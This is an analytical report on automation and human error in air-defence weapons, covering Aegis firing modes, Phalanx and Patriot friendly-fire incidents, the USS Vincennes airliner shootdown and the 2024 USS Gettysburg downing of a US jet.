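| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever matches the rule | Nothing, but can intervene | A few heartbeats |

A crew can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave less time to react. It can also group its rules so that one button turns them all on.

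Only the captain may activate the rules or delegate that power, in writing, to the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting from the combat information center. No electrical power can reach the launchers until an officer turns a key in the Fire Inhibit Switch, even if the computer has issued a command to fire. In the simulator, the officer turned the key back as soon as each missile had left. In a final run, the team let Aegis fire by itself and then pressed an abort button to destroy the missile in flight.

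The conditions were nearly ideal, with a practised team and one target at a time. Scharre's main source, Captain Pete Galluch, also ran the school. He said he was comfortable sailing for months without activating any rules, as long as they were tested and ready.

Scharre credits this caution for the Navy's safety record with Aegis. USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and he found no similar accident in the nearly 30 years that followed. In December 2024, however, USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet, as Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes. If crews rarely switch on Auto-Special, even a long run without accidents is weak evidence that it is safe.

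There is little other evidence. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, compiled public information on 28 systems from many countries. They warned that descriptions of automation were sometimes vague or contradictory, and that they could not be sure what rules of engagement crews followed. Ships should have better documents aboard, because a US military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires their manuals to describe what the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. The finished manuals do not appear to be public.

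### Eighty-three seconds

Navies want automatic firing partly because the Earth is curved. A missile that skims the waves stays below the radar's horizon until it is close. A common approximation for the distance at which a radar can first see it, in kilometres, is:

distance ≈ 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 15 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 83 seconds later. At 900 metres a second, it takes about 28 seconds.

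The crew can't spend all 83 seconds deciding, because its own missile needs time to reach its target. The table assumes that this missile averages 900 metres a second. It shows the effect of three delays between detection and launch, chosen to resemble the manual, Semi-Auto and Auto-Special times in the simulator.

| Delay before launch | Incoming missile's distance at launch | Where the two missiles meet | Time left if the shot misses |
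|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 10 km | 7.5 km | 25 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 19 km | 14 km | 48 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 23.5 km | 18 km | 59 seconds |

A delay of 50 seconds before firing leaves time for one shot, 20 seconds leaves time for two, and 5 seconds leaves time for several. Against the faster missile, a crew that needed 50 seconds would be hit before it fired.

Galluch thought manual control worked well against one or two missiles. But if four appear at once and the crew spends 20 seconds on each in turn, it fires at the last one after 80 seconds, when that missile is only a kilometre away. Galluch also pointed out that the watch has only ten or twelve people, who may be directing fighters and shooting at small boats at the same time.

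### Phalanx and other close-in guns

If the ship's missiles miss, the last defence is often a Phalanx, a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun with its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode it searches for threats, tracks one, decides whether to engage and fires. It follows its own bullets by radar and corrects its aim. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with some kind of human-supervised automatic defence.

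Many American ships without Aegis have another layer of automation, the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines radar tracks with IFF replies and intercepted radio signals. It can then recommend an engagement or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons and launch decoys itself, according to Integrated Publishing's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, another reproduced Navy manual.

A close-in gun has much less time to react than an interceptor missile. The Dutch Goalkeeper, one such gun, has a range of 2 kilometres and reacts in 5 to 6 seconds, according to public figures collected by Watts and Bode. An incoming missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses those 2 kilometres in under 7 seconds. To start shooting at maximum range, the gun has to begin reacting when the missile is nearly 4 kilometres away. If a sailor then took five seconds to approve the shot, the missile would be about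 500 metres from the ship when the gun opened fire.

The same speed makes a mistaken burst hard to stop. The early Phalanx fired 3,000 rounds a minute (Newdick, 2021, *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*). If a sailor took two seconds to notice an error and react, the gun would already have fired 100 rounds. The practical way to prevent such a burst is to keep the gun on standby, but then it won't fire at a missile nobody has noticed.

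### Did the guns malfunction?

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The gun had fired at chaff, a cloud of reflective material that Missouri had launched to confuse missiles. Missouri's executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. One passed through a guest berth, and nobody was hurt.

The accounts differ on how it happened. According to the Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode during an Iraqi missile attack when "for some reason" it malfunctioned. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the real attack before dawn and the accident that afternoon, during a false alarm raised when the crew of the destroyer HMS Exeter mistook smoke from a burning oil well for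 a missile. Missouri's chaff fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun, already set to engage automatically, locked on to it. This account is more detailed, and the Pentagon's short summary may have merged the two events.

If The War Zone is right, the gun probably did what its crew had set it to do. Chaff is supposed to look like a target on radar, and the crew had left the gun on automatic with a friendly ship in the line of fire. A malfunction is still possible, because chaff drifts slowly and a gun designed to stop fast missiles should ignore it. Missouri's own four Phalanx guns were also on automatic during the dawn attack, when the ship launched decoys, and they did not fire. Technicians could fix a malfunction by repairing the one gun, but a weakness to chaff would affect every Phalanx of that version.

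Five years later, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft with its Phalanx during an exercise west of Hawaii. The plane was towing a target, but the gun locked on to the plane instead. Both aviators ejected, and Yugiri's crew rescued them. A Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). In October, Japanese investigators blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain for not catching the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

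So the main error was a human order given too soon. Newdick reports that the tow cable was 2.5 miles long according to American officials, but 100 metres according to a Japanese one. At the plane's speed of 340 knots, a target on the long cable would trail the plane by about 25 seconds, and one on the short cable by only about half a second. The investigators' finding makes more sense with the long cable, because waiting would then have made the shot much safer. Neither Newdick nor the newspaper explains why the gun locked on to the plane. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that let the crew see where it is aiming.

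Guns can also fail mechanically. In 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun on a South African firing range kept shooting, swung towards a neighbouring position and killed nine soldiers. According to *Army of None*, the likely cause was mechanical, not software.

### A Patriot battery and a Navy jet

The clearest case of a crew misunderstanding an automatic mode happened on land. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire without a second check.

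On 2 April the Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's later study of Patriot crews, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, suggests that the missile's seeker may have found the jet by chance, though Army investigators never established why it did.

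The machine had reported a false target, but it fired because people had set it to fire and then unknowingly removed the last safeguard. An officer who turns the Aegis key while Auto-Special is active removes the same safeguard, so the key protects friendly aircraft only if that officer knows which rules are on. Aegis captains are more likely to know, since they approve the rules themselves and usually have long experience. Galluch had served for 18 years when he took command of a destroyer, whereas the lieutenant who decided to fire at the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training.

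The Army also used Patriot's automatic mode for a job it was not designed to do. Its logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets to mistake for the enemy. The Army first instructed Patriot crews not to use the mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley's warnings in 1992 had no effect.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or about 20,000 for every shootdown. At that rate, a trial with 500 flights would have had roughly a 2 per cent chance of producing one. Patriot crews had still repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, according to Scharre, and past tests had shown that the system identified too few aircraft, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot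 missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) was puzzled that no one had properly fixed such a familiar weakness. Its full report is classified.

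## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner that its radar tracked correctly?

USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 because its crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter and then wrongly told their captain that it was diving. All 290 people aboard died. The cruiser's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly throughout, recording a steady climb along a civilian air route.

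Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key based on what others had told him. Unlike the Patriot battery in 2003, Aegis did not fire by itself. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry team finished its report in 25 days, and that report forms the core of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The team had the ship's data tapes, which log every track second by second and many of the buttons that operators pressed. But nobody had recorded the crew's main internal voice circuit, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that draws on interviews with Rogers. The investigators therefore had to rely on memory for who said what and when.

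### Seven minutes

The cruiser Vincennes was already in a gunfight with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The boats had fired on the cruiser's helicopter near the Strait of Hormuz at about 9.45 a.m. Iranian time. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on them and opened fire at 10.13. Seven minutes later a round jammed in the cruiser's forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its rear gun at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center.

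Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 10.17, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Vincennes detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. The crew marked it "unknown assumed enemy", as their orders required for anything coming out of Iran. They checked a list of airline flights but did not find it. In *The Fog of War*, Navy historian Cox (2018) blames this on the dark room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

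The next mistake led the crew to misidentify the airliner. Airliners reply to IFF signals in Mode III, while Mode II is for military aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification checked the airliner with a separate device that receives replies from one chosen distance. He set the distance as the airliner left the runway and did not change it for almost 90 seconds. The device did not follow the track he had selected, so it was still set to receive replies from the airport after the airliner had flown six or seven miles farther.

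Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas may well have answered the ship's identification signal. A sailor saw Mode II, code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14 at about 10.20. Another operator put an F-14 label on the large screens in front of Captain Rogers. The main Aegis computer never linked a Mode II reply to the airliner.

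Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, provided Rogers warned the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. At 20 miles Rogers held his fire because the ship had picked up none of the radar signals an F-14 might give off. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05. By then the air-defence coordinator had pressed the wrong button four times, and he had to find the right one before the missiles could launch. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship.

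Vincennes had been broadcasting warnings for about five minutes. Fogarty counted five on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, while Cox counts seven and three. The ship sent none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. It had only one radio that could transmit on them, and retuning it could take an hour. The warnings gave a course, speed and altitude but did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to listen to the distress frequency.

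The Navy briefed ships arriving in the Gulf that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency, so an aircraft's silence was poor evidence of hostility.

### Why did the crew think it was diving?

The crew's memories match the tapes fairly well at first but later differ from them. The table compares the two using figures from the Department of Defense report.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitudes the crew recalled (feet) |
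|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | 7,000 | 8,000–9,000 |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 9,000–10,500 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700–11,000 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 6,000–10,000 |

The false reports came mainly from a petty officer serving as the tactical information coordinator. He was afraid that the gunboats would distract his superiors from the aircraft, so he used every gap on the voice circuit to update them, and by the end he was yelling. He reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet of altitude per mile, although his own console showed it climbing.

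After the hearings closed, Fogarty called in two Navy medical specialists, who suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. In their view, the petty officer was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, and under stress he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

Fogarty also offered a more ordinary possibility, that the petty officer had read out distances that others heard as altitudes, or had confused the two himself. This deserves more attention than it got, because it fits what he remembered. Distances of 11, 10 and 9 miles would sound like altitudes of 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet, a descent of exactly 1,000 feet a mile. He remembered 10,000 feet at 10 miles. He also remembered no change in altitude between 15 miles and 11. The last altitude he had reported was 11,000 feet, so the distances could only have sounded like a descent once the aircraft was closer than 11 miles.

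Neither explanation accounts for the figure of 7,800 feet, which several people remembered and which appeared in the ship's report that day. The wreckage fell through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds after the missiles hit, and Fogarty concluded that one witness had remembered that reading but placed it too early. The others may have done the same.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

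### The track-number theory

Rogers later gave a different explanation, in which the crew read correct data about the wrong aircraft. According to his interviews with Dotterway, it happened like this:

1. Vincennes detected the airliner and gave it track number 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides detected it too, and reported it over the data link as 4131.
3. Aegis recognised that both tracks were the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474. It did this automatically, without alerting the crew.
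4. Another American ship, far away in the Gulf of Oman, gave the number 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft. The British destroyer HMS Manchester passed that track on to Vincennes.
5. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number and got the A-6, which was descending at 459 knots from 12,000 feet.

If the operator had selected the symbol on the radar picture instead of typing the number, the console would have shown the airliner.

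The tapes confirm much of this. They show the change from 4474 to 4131, and then 4474 coming back from Manchester as the track number of a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. During 10.22, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots. Those speeds match the A-6 much better than the airliner, which never exceeded 385 knots.

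Fogarty's report says that no tracks were mixed up on the data link, because two aircraft never shared track number 4131. This does not address the theory that tracks were mixed up, which depends on track number 4474.

Stronger objections are that no recording contains the question Rogers remembered asking, and that he had an obvious interest in an explanation that blamed the numbering. The tapes also do not show that the A-6 was descending, and a five-second look would hardly have revealed a descent.

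The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The number 4474 left the system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, and no later than 10:23:44. According to Fogarty's reconstruction, Rogers received correct altitudes until about 10:23:45. If that is right, the false reports began after the A-6 had disappeared from the computer. However, some of the crew remembered an earlier descent, and the tapes could not show what Rogers and the two officers beside him did at their own consoles.

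Dotterway tried to settle the matter statistically. She took 18 altitudes the crew remembered, removed two that seemed out of place and seven that roughly agreed with the tapes, and found that the remaining nine followed a descending line. The correlation between time and altitude strengthened from −0.49 to −0.84. She concluded that eight crew members had probably seen data from the A-6.

This is weak support, because she had chosen the points because they disagreed with the climb. The line also depends heavily on one early reading of 12,000 feet. The other eight readings are between 5,500 and 7,800 feet, closer to the altitude of the falling wreckage than to the A-6's 11,900 feet. One came from a sailor whose console did not show altitude and who was repeating what he had heard.

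Cox nevertheless presents the swapped numbers as fact. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper written more than five years after the shootdown, treats them as one possible explanation. The swap may well have helped start the belief that the aircraft was diving, and it is the best available explanation for the speeds. It cannot explain the F-14 label, which came from the IFF mistake, or why the petty officer kept reporting a descent until the ship fired its missiles.

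### Stress, screens or the captain?

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged aircraft 150 times. The aircraft was Iranian military in 125 of those cases and an airliner in only two. A crew with that experience would expect an aircraft it challenged to be military, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

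Stress and expectation explain why people misread the data, but the displays made the mistake harder to catch. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could show the crew's F-14 label, but not the changes in altitude that contradicted it. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a small console display, remember it and look again. One of the large screens also drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, and Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre.

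Still, Crist pointed out that the officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude with a quick look at the console in front of him. The officer had worked with the people making the reports and "had no reason to doubt them". In a sense this was the reverse of automation bias, since he believed his colleagues when the machine was right.

Dotterway puts most of the blame on organisation. She argues that stress mattered less than the lack of negative feedback, the engineering term for checks that catch and correct an error before it grows. Her argument does not depend on the second aircraft.

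For the Gulf, Captain Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and also made him responsible for radio reports to headquarters. That left the usual coordinator's post to an inexperienced officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training. The petty officer thought this coordinator was weak and began to take the lead. So many people had joined the voice circuit that it was hard to get a message across. Nobody was clearly responsible for confirming reports before they reached Rogers.

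According to Cox, critics in the Navy thought Rogers had created his own emergency. Other crews called the ship "robo-cruiser", partly because he handled it so aggressively. That morning he had taken it 50 miles from its assigned station before the squadron commander ordered him back. After the report that a gunboat had fired at the helicopter, he returned at full speed and entered Iranian waters, which Cox says violated standing orders. Cox thinks the gunboat had probably fired only a warning burst. Rear Admiral Less approved the attack on the boats without knowing where the cruiser was. Crowe told the press it had been in international waters, and later admitted this was wrong.

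Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly and acted prudently on the information he had. Rogers was fairly patient with the aircraft, holding his fire at 20 miles although he had permission to shoot. But his decision to pursue the boats put the ship in a gunfight under an airway, and left him less than four minutes to assess the aircraft while he was also fighting the boats. Without the gunfight, he might have checked the aircraft's altitude himself.

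The lack of a check seems the most useful of these explanations. Crews in combat will be frightened and sometimes misread a number, and captains will sometimes be too eager. One person assigned to read the altitude aloud from the console, twice, could have exposed the error whatever its cause.

### What did USS Sides see?

USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft with a less capable radar. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, heard Vincennes identify the aircraft as an F-14. He had his ship's missile radar lock on to it, which would probably have made a fighter react, but the aircraft did not. He also saw that it was climbing and emitting no fighter radar signals, and he decided it was no threat.

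According to Cox, Carlson concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. In Fogarty's account, Carlson's reasons also included the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, which suggests that he had not entirely ruled out a fighter. Two of his crew were more certain. They remembered identifying the aircraft as a regular Iranian passenger flight and reporting this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

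The absence of radar signals reassured Carlson, but Rogers knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off. Carlson's decision was also easier because the aircraft was going to pass his ship, not fly over it, and nobody was shooting at him. Still, his crew read the altitude correctly, so the information was good enough to prevent the mistake.

None of this reached Rogers. Carlson assumed that an Aegis cruiser had a better picture than his own, and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. His assumption was closer to automation bias, except that the machine he trusted was on another ship. The cruiser's radar was accurate, as he assumed, but its crew misinterpreted the data.

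### What did the investigators want to change?

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, and find a way to make the IFF box follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", and asked for more work on how the displays could support fast decisions. The Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, approved the amended recommendations in August 1988. The display recommendations committed the Navy to studying changes but set no date for installing them. Central Command also agreed to correct the order to treat every track from Iran as a presumed enemy.

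Earlier tests had verified Vincennes's radar under realistic conditions, but not its crew's ability to pick out an airliner near a hostile airport. The ship had the Navy's highest readiness ratings. In May it had practised off the Philippines against 17 attacking aircraft, with ordinary air traffic nearby. But the crew had told friend from foe mainly by Mode IV, an encrypted reply that friendly military aircraft can give and airliners cannot. The ship also missed two exercises designed for the Middle East because the Navy had sent it out early. Fogarty recommended that future missile exercises include drones that flew like airliners and gave airliners' IFF replies, close to simulated enemies.

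He also asked for a study of stress among crews who use systems like Aegis, and Crist suggested adding measures of human performance to battle simulations. Around 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Dotterway complained in 1992 that recent studies of the shootdown had concentrated on stress. Her complaint was partly justified, because none of Fogarty's published recommendations dealt with the automatic reuse of track numbers.

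## Why did air-defence ships fail in the Red Sea in 2024?

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets because its crew mistook them for cruise missiles. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. The equipment that should have marked the jets as friendly had been failing for weeks. The sailors on watch did not know this, and they believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

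Earlier that year, in the same campaign, the German frigate Hessen fired at an American drone, and the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt could not launch its missiles for half an hour while under attack. But warships in the region shot down many hostile drones and missiles.

The US Navy released its 152-page investigation report on the Gettysburg case in December 2025, with much of the text blacked out. News accounts of the rest disagree on some details.

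### From the first strike to the second missile

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for a carrier strike group, made up of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and the ships and aircraft around it. The group was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships for about a year. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A joint exercise planned for ten days lasted only two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December and took no part in planning the group's first strike on Yemen three days later.

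Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline. The carrier launched the strike at about 5 p.m. GMT, and Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share tracks, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. The air-defence commander had not fully approved the plan for that night, and some units had never received it. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

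As the jets returned, a new watch took over in Gettysburg's combat information center. The new operators did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage because the ship's helicopter was landing. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still in the air, one of them a tanker that had just refuelled the other. They appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts approaching the carrier.

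Gettysburg fired its first missile at 2.25 a.m. Yemen time (11.25 p.m. GMT). The tanker's crew thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers pulled them from the water.

The second missile followed about a minute later. The other jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out and watched it pass one or two plane-lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. AP (2025) reported that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. Both accounts may be right, because this kind of missile needs the ship's radar beam at the end of its flight and would probably miss if the ship's crew switched the beam off. Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

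A military lawyer was the first on the admiral's staff to notice that the supposed cruise missile now had the blue symbol of a friendly track. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who follows the fighting for the admiral and can cancel another ship's engagement, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

The delay probably mattered less than it seems to, because Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute. An order given after the first report could not have saved the tanker, but a very quick one might have stopped the second missile. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have intervened before that second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). For the rest of the five minutes, the danger was mainly to the third jet.

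### How the faults changed the picture

Radar shows an aircraft's position and speed, but usually not whose it is. An Aegis crew relies on other sources to identify it, and on this night several of them were unreliable at once. The table lists the faults TWZ reported from the investigation.

| Source | What it normally adds | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply that marks an aircraft as friendly | Replies were out of date, did not appear, or did not match up with other ships' data |
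| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | The network dropped out repeatedly, and the position reports had a fault of their own |
| Main radar | An unbroken track of each aircraft | The crew reduced coverage while the helicopter landed |
| Radar aircraft overhead | A second view of the same sky | Its radar had problems too |

When an aircraft reappears after a gap in radar coverage, the computer may start a new track without the identity the crew gave the old one. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, thinks something like this happened. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, which he wrote before the Navy released its report, he says that at least one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet, that the crew then reduced the radar coverage, and that somebody labelled the jet an incoming missile when it reappeared.

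Eyer also writes that another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer. He does not name his sources. The investigation confirms that the crew had reduced the radar coverage, but the published extracts do not mention the IFF reply or the stuck message.

With the identity missing, the jets were "unknown", which was an accurate description of what the computer had. The crew's mistake was to treat this as good evidence that they were hostile. How good it is depends on how often IFF fails. Suppose that 20 objects are approaching, 18 of them friendly jets and two of them missiles, which never answer:

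- If IFF misses one friendly jet in 100, an object that doesn't answer has about a 92 per cent chance of being a missile.
- If IFF misses 30 in 100, the chance is only 27 per cent.

The symbol on the screen is the same in both cases. A watch team that thinks IFF is working will assume something like the first figure. If the team also believes that all the friendly jets have landed, it will think the object is almost certainly a missile.

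### Was it poor training or poor equipment?

In its public summary, the Navy blamed people and organisation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. It doesn't mention Link 16, IFF or Aegis. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures had contributed, but its own account describes the IFF malfunction.

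The Navy has good reason for its emphasis. Investigators found that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This looks like automation bias, because other evidence, some of it on the carrier, contradicted what the screens seemed to show.

The software fault also can't explain why this happened on Gettysburg and not elsewhere. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. Gettysburg is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet. Other crews may have been luckier or better at working around the fault.

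But working equipment would probably have saved the jets even with this crew. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends an encrypted IFF challenge (Mode 5) before any missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. So the accident required both the equipment faults and the crew's failure to make up for them. The investigators cited both the ship's deficient equipment and its poorly prepared watchstanders in their conclusion, so the summary is misleading because it leaves out the equipment.

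Officials said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies, slightly less than the lost jet's price of about $60 million. Some of that money went on faults unrelated to Gettysburg, so the total doesn't show how much the equipment was to blame. But the Navy is unlikely to have spent it if it thought better training was enough.

The investigators criticised the captain, Hodges, most harshly, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Several accounts say the Navy relieved him, which suggests punishment, but The Washington Times reports that he had finished a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published what action it took against anyone.

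### What did the Navy know beforehand?

Gettysburg had just come out of a long refit that updated Aegis and the ship's radars. The Navy cut cruiser crews from 350 sailors to 45 during such refits, according to WHRO (2025), and Gettysburg's full crew returned only 12 to 18 months before the deployment. GAO reported that Navy inspectors found several parts of the weapons systems inoperable or degraded in January 2024. The Navy fixed some of the problems, and that June the ship shot down a test target with its updated software. It deployed in September.

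The June test was useful evidence that Gettysburg could hit what it aimed at, but much weaker evidence that the crew could tell a missile from a friendly jet returning during an attack. The updated combat system was still unverified for that task, in the sense this report uses for other systems.

Early in the deployment, the Navy found "significant degradation" in how Gettysburg exchanged tracks and identities with other units, according to Business Insider. Watchstanders described frequent IFF failures of several kinds. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives an average of 11 a day but doesn't identify the source of that figure.

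The Navy knew about the faults, but the people who most needed that information that night didn't have it. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Better-trained operators might have tested IFF when they took over the watch, but it is hard to allow for a fault that nobody has mentioned. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

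More seriously, Eyer alleges that the Navy rushed the software to the ship without disclosing its faults. He says that Link 16 position reports, electronic warfare reports and Mode 5 replies tended to get stuck in it. The investigation found problems with the Link 16 reports and the Mode 5 replies, which makes his account more credible. But the officer who briefed reporters said that the Navy had "discovered" the IFF fault was fleet-wide, which suggests that it learned this later. No public document settles whether the developers knew about the faults before they delivered the software.

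### Hessen and Iver Huitfeldt

Like Gettysburg, the German frigate Hessen fired on a friendly aircraft, but Hessen's missiles missed. In late February 2024, a few days after joining the European Union's escort mission, the frigate fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone that its crew could not identify. The German defence ministry said the crew had first asked allied forces in the area, and none had recognised the drone as theirs.

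Business Insider attributes the miss to a malfunction in Hessen's radar system. The fault saved the Reaper, but a fault that makes two missiles miss a propeller-driven drone could also make them miss a Houthi weapon. However, Hessen shot down two hostile drones the next day.

Hessen's crew asked allies about the aircraft, which Gettysburg's crew did not do. The answer was wrong because the allies who replied evidently did not know about every American flight. Such a check is only as reliable as the list of flights it uses, as was also true of the list of airline flights on USS Vincennes.

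Iver Huitfeldt had the opposite problem. Its weapons failed during a real attack. On 9 March 2024, a fault between its radar and its combat system kept it from launching its air-defence missiles for about 30 minutes, and up to half of its 76-millimetre gun shells exploded too early. The ship still shot down four drones, and nobody was hurt. The captain gave these details in a message that the Danish military news outlet Olfi published in April, and complained that the trouble had been known for years.

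The crew survived 30 minutes without missiles partly because it faced drones, which are much slower than sea-skimming missiles and easier to stop with a gun. Denmark's defence minister dismissed the chief of defence, General Flemming Lentfer, the day after Olfi's story appeared, because Lentfer had not told him about the failures. As on Gettysburg, the people relying on faulty equipment had not been told about its faults.

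### Successful intercepts and quick fixes

These failures were exceptions in a campaign that mostly went well for the ships. By December 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation, and they are not known to have hit an American warship. Some of the attacks would have missed anyway, so this record doesn't directly give a success rate for Aegis, but it is far better evidence than any peacetime trial that the system can find and destroy drones and missiles in combat.

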